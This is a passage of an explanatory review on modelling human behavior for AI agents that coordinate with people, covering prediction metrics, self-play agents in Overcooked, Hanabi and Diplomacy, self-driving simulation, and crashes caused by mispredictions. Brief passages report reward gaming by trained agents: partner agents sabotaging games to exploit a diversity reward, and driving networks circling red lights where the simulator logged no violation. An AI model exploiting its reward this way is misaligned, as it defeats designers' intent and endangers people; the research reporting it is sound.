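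Other measures may predict driving performance better than displacement error does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores for systems that plan the car's own path. Across seven systems, higher displacement error tended to go with worse performance in simulated drives, but the rank correlation of −0.36 was not statistically significant. A score that included collisions, staying on the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with simulated performance across eight systems.

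*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that substantially better calibration helped a robot plan around pedestrians, while lower average error did not necessarily help. Good calibration means that an area with a stated 95% chance of containing the pedestrian does contain the pedestrian about 95% of the time. The trade-off was that the robot took somewhat longer routes.

### Measuring the errors that matter

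Some aspects of behavior affect the outcome more than others, and so need more accurate modeling. To find them, Markkula and Dogar suggest asking how far one could simplify an aspect before interactions between people turned out differently. Researchers can then remove that aspect from a model and check, in simulation or with real participants, whether the outcome changes. Models should be more accurate when a failure could kill someone, or when the machine can leave a person with no good response, as when a car pulls out too late for anyone to brake.

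Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, offer a way to find harmful prediction errors after the fact. They measure regret, which is the reward of the best action the robot could have taken, given what people actually did, minus the reward of the action it took. A wrong prediction that doesn't affect the robot's choice adds no regret.

Plain differences in reward can be hard to compare across situations. In one scene, a car wrongly predicted that a stopped truck would move off, and it crashed. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid traffic. The two had almost the same regret, 11.4 and 11.7. The researchers therefore used the Boltzmann formula to turn the rewards of the robot's options into probabilities, and took the difference between those probabilities. On this 0-to-1 scale, the crash scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

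Among 96 simulated driving scenes of 20 seconds each, the 20 with the highest regret overlapped by only 35% with the 20 that had the highest average prediction error. In one high-error scene, the car kept predicting that a faraway vehicle would change lanes, but the error made no difference to its driving.

Nakamura and colleagues then set aside 20 scenes for testing and retrained part of the predictor on some of the other 76. The table gives the results for the high-regret test scenes.

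| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.5 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.2 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.8 |
| All 76 | 1.2 |

Training on the 20 high-regret scenes cut the collision cost by 65%, much more than training on 20 random ones. Training on all 76 cut it further, even though the average prediction error on the test scenes was about 0.33 meters in both cases. But only three of the test scenes were high-regret, so the exact figures aren't very reliable.

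Regret also has two weaknesses. It is calculated as if people would have done the same thing had the robot acted differently, which may not be true. It also depends on the outcome of a decision, so a good decision can score badly. In the yielding example, waiting is the right decision, but the other driver yields in 1,999 of 2,000 encounters, and in each of those waiting has a regret of 1 while going first has a regret of zero. Waiting scores better only once the data includes enough drivers who fail to yield.

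## Why do agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people?

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, so training requires no recordings of people. Programs trained this way became stronger than any human at chess, Go and poker. When such an agent plays with people, it responds as if they played exactly as it does, which is in effect its human behavior model. People rarely play that way, but how much this matters depends on the game.

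### An opponent's mistakes and a partner's mistakes

Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small games in which the agent goes left or right, and then the person does. In the competitive game, the person tries to minimize the agent's payoff. The agent goes right, where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players get the same payoff. The agent goes left, where a perfect partner would get them both 8, but the person makes a mistake and they both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

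The agent wrongly assumes in both games that the person will play perfectly. If the person makes any other move, the agent gets more than the 3 it planned for in the competitive game, but less than the 8 it planned for in the cooperative game.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that in a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent. An agent with that strategy doesn't need to predict people well. Self-play offers no such guarantee in cooperative games, even with unlimited computing power. An agent trained this way can fail even with a competent partner, if that partner does the job differently from the copies it trained with.

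### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this with their cooking game, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or use whatever is in front of them. The five kitchens pose different problems:

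- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver soup.
- In Coordination Ring, both cooks have to travel around a narrow loop without blocking each other.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, the cooks do best if they pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

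One of the two networks that copied recorded players served as a practice partner, and the other was the human proxy. The researchers excluded pairs who scored below roughly what one person could score alone, so both networks copied people who were at least fairly competent.

Four agents each played 400-step games with the human proxy: one trained by self-play, one trained in a small population of other agents, one trained with the practice partner, and the practice partner itself, which was a plain copy of human play. The self-play and population agents did very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the proxy, where they struggled to match even the practice partner. The agent trained with the practice partner did much better with the proxy. It still did worse than an agent trained with the proxy itself, because its model of people contained errors.

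The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the practice partner scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the rest. In some kitchens, it and a person scored higher than two people playing together. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than when the agents played with the proxy.

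Carroll and colleagues suspect that the advantage shrank because people adapt to their partner, unlike the proxy. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent, which had never learned to adapt, kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move. In Coordination Ring, it usually acted as if traffic went in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The practice partner was also a poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the agent trained with it did less well.

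The result also depends on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 games that broke off early or in which the person didn't cooperate, often because they were watching the agent or getting in its way to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense in a study of teamwork, but a machine in public will also meet people who deliberately test how it reacts.

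The study also tested planners, which were fast enough for only two of the kitchens. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. It did badly with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moved with perfect efficiency, and the proxy was much slower. A planner that had an exact model of the proxy did far better. But a planner that used the practice partner as its model could do very badly with the proxy, even though both networks were trained on data from the same set of recordings. The pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

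The researchers had removed all randomness from the cooks' choices to make planning feasible, so nothing could break the loop. Real people would probably have tried something else. Still, a planner that treats its model's predictions as certain can do worse than one that assumes perfect play, even when the model describes people better.

### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible habits?

The self-play agents may have failed because their partners did the job in incompatible ways, or because the agents ended up in situations they had never practiced. In the second case, an erratic practice partner could help by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the population agent should also have been more robust, but it did no better.

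Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that much of the problem comes from agents not having practiced the situations that arise with other partners. They trained ten self-play agents separately in each kitchen and paired them with one another, a test known as cross-play. They then trained ten more agents, each of which still practiced only with itself but started its practice games from situations that had come up in games between different agents.

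| Kitchen | Self-play agent with its own copy | Separately trained self-play agents together | The same, after practice from varied situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The agents had no real problem in two of the five kitchens. In the other three, varied practice recovered most of the lost points without teaching the agents anything about their partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is not a suitable test of coordination with unfamiliar partners. They also played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the one trained on human data. When a person left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents could get stuck in a corner or keep picking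 up and putting down the same onion.

This mostly changes the explanation of the 2019 result. Self-play agents did do worse with people, but much of the remedy may be broader practice rather than a better model of human habits. However, Gessler and colleagues tested agents with other agents, and a person may do things that none of those agents would. The agents trained with varied practice also still had a gap of 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit, since they did better with their own copies too.

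### Secret codes in Hanabi

Broader practice does not help when two players attach different meanings to the same action. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone drives on the same side.

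Researchers often study conventions with the card game Hanabi. Players work together to build five piles of cards, one per color, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token on a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one color or one number. Three wrongly played cards end the game. Hints are scarce, so good players infer more from a hint than the color or number it identifies.

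Self-play agents can develop private codes that other agents misread. In the card game Hanabi, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found an agent that hinted at a certain color to mean "discard your first card". Another agent, trained by the same method, took that hint to mean "play your second card". Such agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with separately trained agents. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had reported a similar result for two earlier learning methods, whose separately trained agents scored barely above zero together.

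Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Nine of the levers pay 1 point if both people choose the same one, and the tenth pays 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine because that earns the most with its own copy. A separately trained agent may settle on any of the nine, so two such agents match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which each can single out because its payoff is different.

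Their method, other-play, finds such choices by relabeling the game at random during training. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average score when the first player follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Self-play looks for the policies that maximize

J(π₁, π₂)

while other-play maximizes

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabelings φ

A relabeling φ swaps names without changing the rules or payoffs, for example by exchanging two of the 1-point levers. If the agent picks a 1-point lever, its relabeled partner picks the same one only a ninth of the time. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so it stays the same under every relabeling. In Hanabi, the researchers shuffled the colors separately for each player, so a code such as "red means play your newest card" stopped working in training.

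| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also learning to predict which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered the agents' scores with their usual partners and greatly improved their scores with others. But the extra prediction task, which made agents rely more on the facts of the game, helped more by itself than other-play did.

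Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents whose training differed only in its random starting point, so doing well with separately trained agents is weak evidence that an agent will do well with people.

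Other-play removes only the codes that depend on the labels it shuffles. One of the agents in the study used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are named. Designers also have to know which relabelings leave the game unchanged, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends the method beyond relabeling to other equivalences that a program can learn.

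Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which conventions matter more. In a simple one, only one cook can see which soup to make. That cook can give up points to show the other the recipe, or signal it without losing any, for example by leaving an ingredient on a counter. Self-play agents averaged 154 points with their own copies and −55 with separately trained agents. Practice in varied situations raised the score with separately trained agents only to −17, and other-play raised it to 4. Unfamiliar situations explain much less of the failure here than they did in the original kitchens.

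### Which partner do people prefer?

People can prefer one AI partner to another even when they don't score significantly higher with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The participants didn't know which was which. The researchers expected the other-play agent to score higher and be more popular, but they found no significant difference in score, and people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player.

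Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far more with the other-play agent. One participant earned 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot, but still reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Another complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". The 19 more experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than the 10 novices did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. They also note that other-play assumes a partner trained to play with strangers, while human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards.

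A larger study by the same group complicates this. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight agents. This time, people gave SmartBot and the other-play agent similar teamwork ratings, possibly because fewer of them were experienced players. Novices in the first study had also rated the two about equally. People don't object to partners just because they are learned, since some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that starts from play based only on the facts of the game, with no hidden meanings.

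The team's score was only weakly related to how people rated their partner, with a correlation of 0.20 after the researchers excluded an agent that moved at random. An agent's average score with unrelated agents was not significantly related to its rating. Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. Participants could press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. Of the card plays they marked, 43% involved a card that the agent already had enough information to identify as unplayable.

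### Language models invent conventions too

Agents can rely on a private convention even without self-play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of language models a written description of a small game. The first player sees a cat or a dog, and the second has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to show the second player the animal. Since the two have never agreed on what the light means, their best option is to show the animal and take a certain 5 points.

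Most pairs scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched on the light to mean "cat" after noting that the choice was arbitrary, while GPT-5.2 decided that the natural meaning was "dog". Greater capability did not reliably help. The small model Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy that much larger ones missed, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Instructing both players to avoid arbitrary conventions made them consistently choose the safe option, but it also made them too cautious to try to establish a convention in games where they could have worked one out during play.

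### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, but they need one another's support to advance. In the "no-press" version, they can communicate only through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA for this game by self-play, without human data. The same method produced superhuman play in a two-player version, which is purely competitive.

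In the seven-player games, by contrast, one DORA agent did poorly when it played with six agents built from human data. One agent built from human data did extremely poorly when it played with six copies of DORA, whichever human-data agent the researchers used. These results are better explained by each group having settled on its own way of playing, in which no member could gain by changing alone but a newcomer with other habits did badly, than by DORA simply being weak. If DORA were weak, the human-data agent should have done well in the second test. The 2021 tests used agents built from human data rather than people, so they are indirect evidence about human players.

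Self-play has also worked well in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate, so having more than two players is not enough to cause this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that complex cooperative games can have many workable conventions, of which people use only a few. Their clearest example is language, because agents that learned to talk only by talking to one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Starting DORA's self-play from a model that imitated human play improved its results with human-like agents, but the agent still drifted away from strategies that fit with human play. Training for their own agent, Diplodocus, also penalized departures from human play, and two versions of it had the highest average scores among regular participants in a 200-game tournament with 62 people.

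## Can an agent work with people without a model built from human data?

Researchers have tried two ways to train agents without a large record of human behavior. One uses no human data and gives the agent such varied practice that a person is just one more unfamiliar partner. The other trains the agent mostly by self-play but penalizes it for departing from a rough model of human behavior.

### Partners with different skills

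Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced fictitious co-play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, varying only the random starting point, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved three versions of each agent, from before training, when it reached half its final score, and the end of training. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool of 96. The partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

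In a study using the cooking game, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent, which had trained with varied partners, delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to the other agents. One of the others had trained with a network that copied human players, as in the 2019 Overcooked study. But Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five games in each kitchen and used half of that data to build the network, so an agent trained using a larger human dataset might have done better.

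The less skilled partners were essential. An agent trained only with the fully trained versions averaged 4.7 deliveries per game with a human proxy, compared with 10.6 when the less skilled partners were included. With an untrained partner, it averaged 1.0 instead of 8.6. It also did significantly worse with people. One likely reason is that the participants rarely moved. Expert agents seldom stand still, so an agent that has practiced only with them has little experience of someone standing in its way.

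Training partners from different random starting points doesn't guarantee that they learn different conventions. Sarkar and colleagues therefore train partners one after another, and reward each new partner for scoring well with a copy of itself but badly with the most compatible earlier partner. An agent can exploit this rule by putting a plate in an odd place at the start of the game, then sabotaging the game if the other player doesn't pick the plate up. It then scores badly with earlier partners even if it cooks the same way they do. To prevent this, the researchers also start games from situations that arose with a mixture of partners, and reward the agent for cooperating from then on. The agent can then no longer infer from a missed signal that sabotage will be rewarded.

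### Varying the kitchen as well

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary self-play but varies the task. In its example game, two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points only if they go to different goal squares. If the layout never changes, a self-play agent can learn a fixed routine such as "I go up and you go down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. A fictitious co-play agent can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but in the paper's tests it failed when the squares moved.

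Jha and colleagues moved the players and the goals at random before every game. They tested their agents with separately trained partners on a layout that none of them had practiced. The agents scored 0.931, while a perfect response to the partner would score 0.955. A fixed routine helps little when the layout keeps changing, so the agent probably has to learn to watch where its partner is going.

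The researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens for the cooking game. In their study with people, agents trained across many kitchens scored higher than agents trained with a varied population in a single kitchen, and people rated them as better partners than agents from every other method tested. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that self-play agents fail in this game largely because they end up in situations they have not practiced.

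Varying only the task leaves some conventions in place. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested this with a game in which both players have to reach the same goal and stay there. Agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method coped with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. When both the locations and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with CECP, which varies partners as well as tasks.

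CECP first trains several self-play agents across randomly generated kitchens and saves versions from early, middle and late in training. It then trains a new agent with these frozen partners, again across generated kitchens. An earlier attempt by Jha and colleagues to combine varied kitchens with varied partners had not worked well. Zhang and colleagues added a second training task, in which the agent's network has to predict the next state of the game. Doing this well requires predicting the partner's move, so the agent acquires a kind of human behavior model, built from simulated partners. The model predicted the movements of real participants better than chance. Its estimates of participants' skill also loosely matched their self-reported experience with the game.

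Zhang and colleagues tested CECP with 73 people. Each person played in just one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with one 200-step game for each of six agents. The five agents besides CECP came from fictitious co-play, Jha and colleagues' method, Sarkar and colleagues' method, MEP and PACE. MEP rewards variety in the pool of partners, and PACE rewards an agent for working out who its partner is. CECP had a significantly higher average score than all five, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

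The result is impressive because CECP had never practiced in either kitchen, while four of its five rivals had trained specifically for the kitchen they were tested in. These were also the two kitchens where Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents lost the most points with unfamiliar partners. But none of the six agents had learned from human data, so the study can't show whether human data would have helped.

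### A partner who wants something else

The simulated partners described so far differ in skill and habits, but they all learned to maximize the same score. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, argue that people often don't maximize that score. They built a kitchen that accepts soups of three onions or three tomatoes, with the tomatoes farther away. Onion soup was more efficient, so every partner in the fictitious co-play pool learned to cook only that. When a person started a tomato soup, the trained agent added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless.

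More partners of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because they would all cook onion soup too. Yu and colleagues instead give each practice partner a hidden reward, made by assigning random weights to events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. One player learns to maximize this hidden reward while the other learns to maximize the real score. The researchers then remove near-duplicate partners, mix the rest with ordinary ones, and train the final agent with the whole pool.

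The agent averaged 277.9 points with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots. Agents from three other methods, which trained them with partners that all pursued the game's score, averaged 15.6 to 23.3. With a less extreme script, which spent half its time placing tomatoes and half trying to deliver soup, the agent averaged 234.6 and the others between 165 and 180.

Sixty volunteers then played in five groups, one for each kitchen. In free play, they preferred the agent trained with biased partners. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, only that agent ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot someone had started, averaging 1.4 times per game. It did about as well as the others with people who cooked onions. Among the three onion-only kitchens, it was clearly better only in the most complex one.

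The designers still have to choose the list of events, and the agent gets no practice with preferences that can't be expressed in terms of those events. Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward can account for any fixed way of playing, but the proof doesn't cover people who change their behavior in response to the agent. Without human data, there is also no way to tell during training which preferences are common. Strouse and colleagues had similarly warned that their own method may produce poor partners if its reward doesn't match how people approach a task.

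### Staying close to human play

Recordings of people contain information about both their conventions and their preferences. A copy of human play also contains human mistakes, however, and it becomes unreliable in situations that nobody recorded. Human-regularized methods use the copy only as an anchor. The researchers train it by behavior cloning, freeze it, and then train an agent to maximize

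expected reward − λ × distance from the anchor

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent and the anchor give every action the same probability. Depending on the version used, it grows large when the agent often does things that people rarely do, or when it rarely does things that people often do. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, training is ordinary self-play, and when it is very high, the agent copies the anchor.

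A planning method called piKL uses the first version of the penalty. For a single choice, the best trade-off between reward and distance is

P(agent takes action) ∝ P(person takes action) × exp(value of the action / λ)

If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the formula is the Boltzmann model with beta equal to 1/λ. Otherwise, it starts from what people usually do and shifts probability toward actions with higher value.

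Suppose a robot meets someone in a corridor where people keep right 95% of the time, and λ is 1. If both sides are equally good, the robot also keeps right 95% of the time. If going left is worth 1 unit more, the robot goes left about 13% of the time, and if it is worth 5 units more, about 89%. A large enough gain therefore overrides human habit, but habit decides the choices that would otherwise be arbitrary, which self-play agents settle in incompatible ways.

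Diplodocus, the agent that did well with people in Diplomacy, used this kind of penalty. The penalty applies throughout training, so it keeps pulling the agent back toward human play.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes piKL3, an agent for the card game Hanabi, which was tested alongside a simpler agent trained with a partner that copied human players. When paired with strangers of varying skill, both agents scored higher than human experts did. The experts had each played for more than 500 hours, but the setting didn't suit them because many advanced players mostly play with people they know. With expert partners, the human experts clearly outscored both agents. Each group had few games. Since the simpler agent also beat the experts when playing with strangers, piKL3's penalty for departing from human-like play may not explain the result.

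Such methods have been hard to compare because much of the human data and many of the proxies were private. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, set up a shared test for Hanabi. They trained human proxies on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a website, first by behavior cloning and then by self-play with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy. They published only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that need little human data. The proxies stay on the researchers' server, and entrants must register an evaluation before their agent can play 1,000 games with the proxies. This makes it harder to tune an agent to the proxies' quirks. An optional second test measures how well an agent predicts human moves in unpublished games.

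Dizdarević and colleagues report that current methods, including some that use no human data, have significant difficulty with the challenge. A good score would still be only indirect evidence of success with people. All the recorded games use conventions from one family, though players mix and adapt them. The proxies respond to events within a game but, unlike people, don't learn from one game to the next. They were also trained with the same kind of penalty that some entrants will use, which may give those entrants an advantage.

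### Self-play on the road

The strongest case for doing without human data comes from driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple built a simulator called GIGAFLOW and trained a single network to control all of its cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, without any recordings of human driving. These simulated road users covered 1.6 billion kilometers in one training run of under ten days. The network beat the best earlier systems on three public driving benchmarks, including systems designed for a single benchmark.

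On one benchmark, the driving network collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and its developers judged that it could have avoided only five of those collisions. In a separate test, it drove more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. That result is weak evidence of how it would do with people, because every other vehicle was a copy of the same network, set to put safety first. Self-play agents in Overcooked also did very well with their own copies.

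No one tested GIGAFLOW with live human drivers or pedestrians, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that all their work was in simulation. On one benchmark, the other vehicles followed hand-written rules. On the other two, the vehicles used a formula to keep a safe distance from the one ahead, and on one of these they also followed paths that human drivers had taken. The network therefore handled traffic it had not trained with, while many of the kitchen agents failed with unfamiliar partners, but its test was easier than driving among people.

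Part of the explanation is that GIGAFLOW's training was much more varied than ordinary self-play. Each road user gets its own random weights for goals such as reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and obeying red lights. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run lights, and a few drive against the traffic. A driver can't see the others' weights, so it has to learn to cope with all these kinds of driving. This is much the same idea as Yu and colleagues' hidden rewards. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that self-play without random weights did not carry over well to rule-based traffic, even after 100 billion training steps, and it attributes GIGAFLOW's robustness to those weights.

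GIGAFLOW's designers also supplied some human conventions. The reward favors staying in lane and penalizes running red lights and stop signs, so the network doesn't have to discover these rules. The score in Overcooked has no term for conventions such as which way to walk around the kitchen. Driving probably also requires less teamwork than Overcooked, because a car can often brake when it has misjudged another driver, while a cook in the Forced Coordination layout can't serve a soup alone.

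Networks trained by self-play can fail to learn a convention that the reward leaves out, as an attempt to follow GIGAFLOW's approach shows. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on real roads. They kept the random weights but gave no reward for yielding at the lines where a side road meets a main road. In 63 test scenes, two cars driven by copies of the same network approached such a junction on a collision course. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the one on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the lines from the network changed which car yielded in only one scene.

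The copies had developed their own way of deciding who goes first, which often contradicted the traffic code. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. The networks also drove around some red lights in the oncoming lane, where the simulator didn't register a violation. They had about a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's networks and much less practice, so they aren't a fair measure of what the approach can achieve. But more practice with copies wouldn't necessarily correct a rule that already works among them.

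A small amount of human data might be enough for an agent to work with people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rewarded their cars only with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, then added a penalty for driving differently from a network that copied recorded driving. The table shows how often the car caused a collision when the other road users replayed recorded movements. The imitation system learned mainly by copying recordings.

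| Recorded driving used | Imitation system | Self-play with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% (no penalty) |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

Thirty minutes of recordings cut the collision rate by about two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. In a comparison of collision severity, the share of at-fault collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23% to 2%. The cars also kept longer distances and took longer to reach their goals. But the car left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes with 30 minutes of data compared with 0.6% without the penalty.

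The replays may exaggerate how much the penalty reduces collisions. Replayed road users move as they did around the original car, so a car that drives much like the original is less likely to get in their way. Replayed road users also can't brake or swerve in response to the new car, as a person might. In the 200 hardest scenes, the cars trained with the penalty still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well these results carry over to real roads.

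*SPACeR* (2025) also anchors self-play to human driving, because cars that only maximize a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that penalizing departures from human driving ties a car to the recorded demonstrations and limits what it can discover. That would matter most in emergencies, which recordings rarely include. But Cornelisse and colleagues' cars drove far better than the imitation models they were anchored to, so the penalty does leave room for improvement.

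## What has gone wrong when self-driving cars mispredicted others?

Self-driving cars have crashed into buses, a towed truck, another car and a pedestrian after mispredicting their movements. In several of these crashes, the self-driving car had detected the other road user in good time.

Much of the evidence comes from recall reports. A company that finds a safety defect in its cars on US roads must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. These reports give the company's own explanation of the cause. In a recall of self-driving cars, the company usually updates the software on its own fleet, often before it files the report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also reviewed the 737 MAX, investigates independently but takes on far fewer cases.

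| Where and when | What the software predicted | What happened | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, February 2016 | A bus would slow down | The bus kept going | Wrong intention |
| Tempe, March 2018 | An object would stay still or travel along the next lane | A woman walked across the road | Wrong intention, after repeated misclassification |
| San Francisco, March 2023 | A bus would keep moving | The bus braked | Wrong motion model |
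| Phoenix, December 2023 | A towed truck would move differently | It stayed partly in the car's lane | Wrong motion model |
| Las Vegas, April 2025 | A car edging out of a driveway would enter the road | It stopped | False certainty |
| Austin and elsewhere, from September 2025 | The car was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle | The bus had stopped for children | A new predictor upset an existing rule |

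The San Francisco and Phoenix crashes had more to do with how vehicles move than with what people choose to do.

### A bus that did not yield

On February 14, 2016, a Google test car preparing to turn right in Mountain View, California, detected sandbags around a storm drain. The lane was wide enough for some cars to turn while others went straight, and the car had to move left within the lane to get around the sandbags. A bus was approaching from behind. According to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (2016), the car pulled out at 2 mph and its left front fender hit the side of the bus, which was traveling at 15 mph. None of the 15 passengers was injured.

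Chris Urmson, who led the project, said the car had tracked the bus, but "we thought the bus was going to slow down". As in the yielding example, the plan worked only if the other driver gave way. The test driver could have taken over but also expected the bus to yield. A human supervisor offers little protection against mistakes they would make too. Google later said it had adjusted its software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than other traffic.

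### A pedestrian with no predicted goal

In Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then assigned a goal typical of that class, such as continuing along the lane, and combined the goal with the object's past positions to predict its path. When the classification changed, the software stopped using the past positions, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although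 it could project a path from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

It never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
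| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

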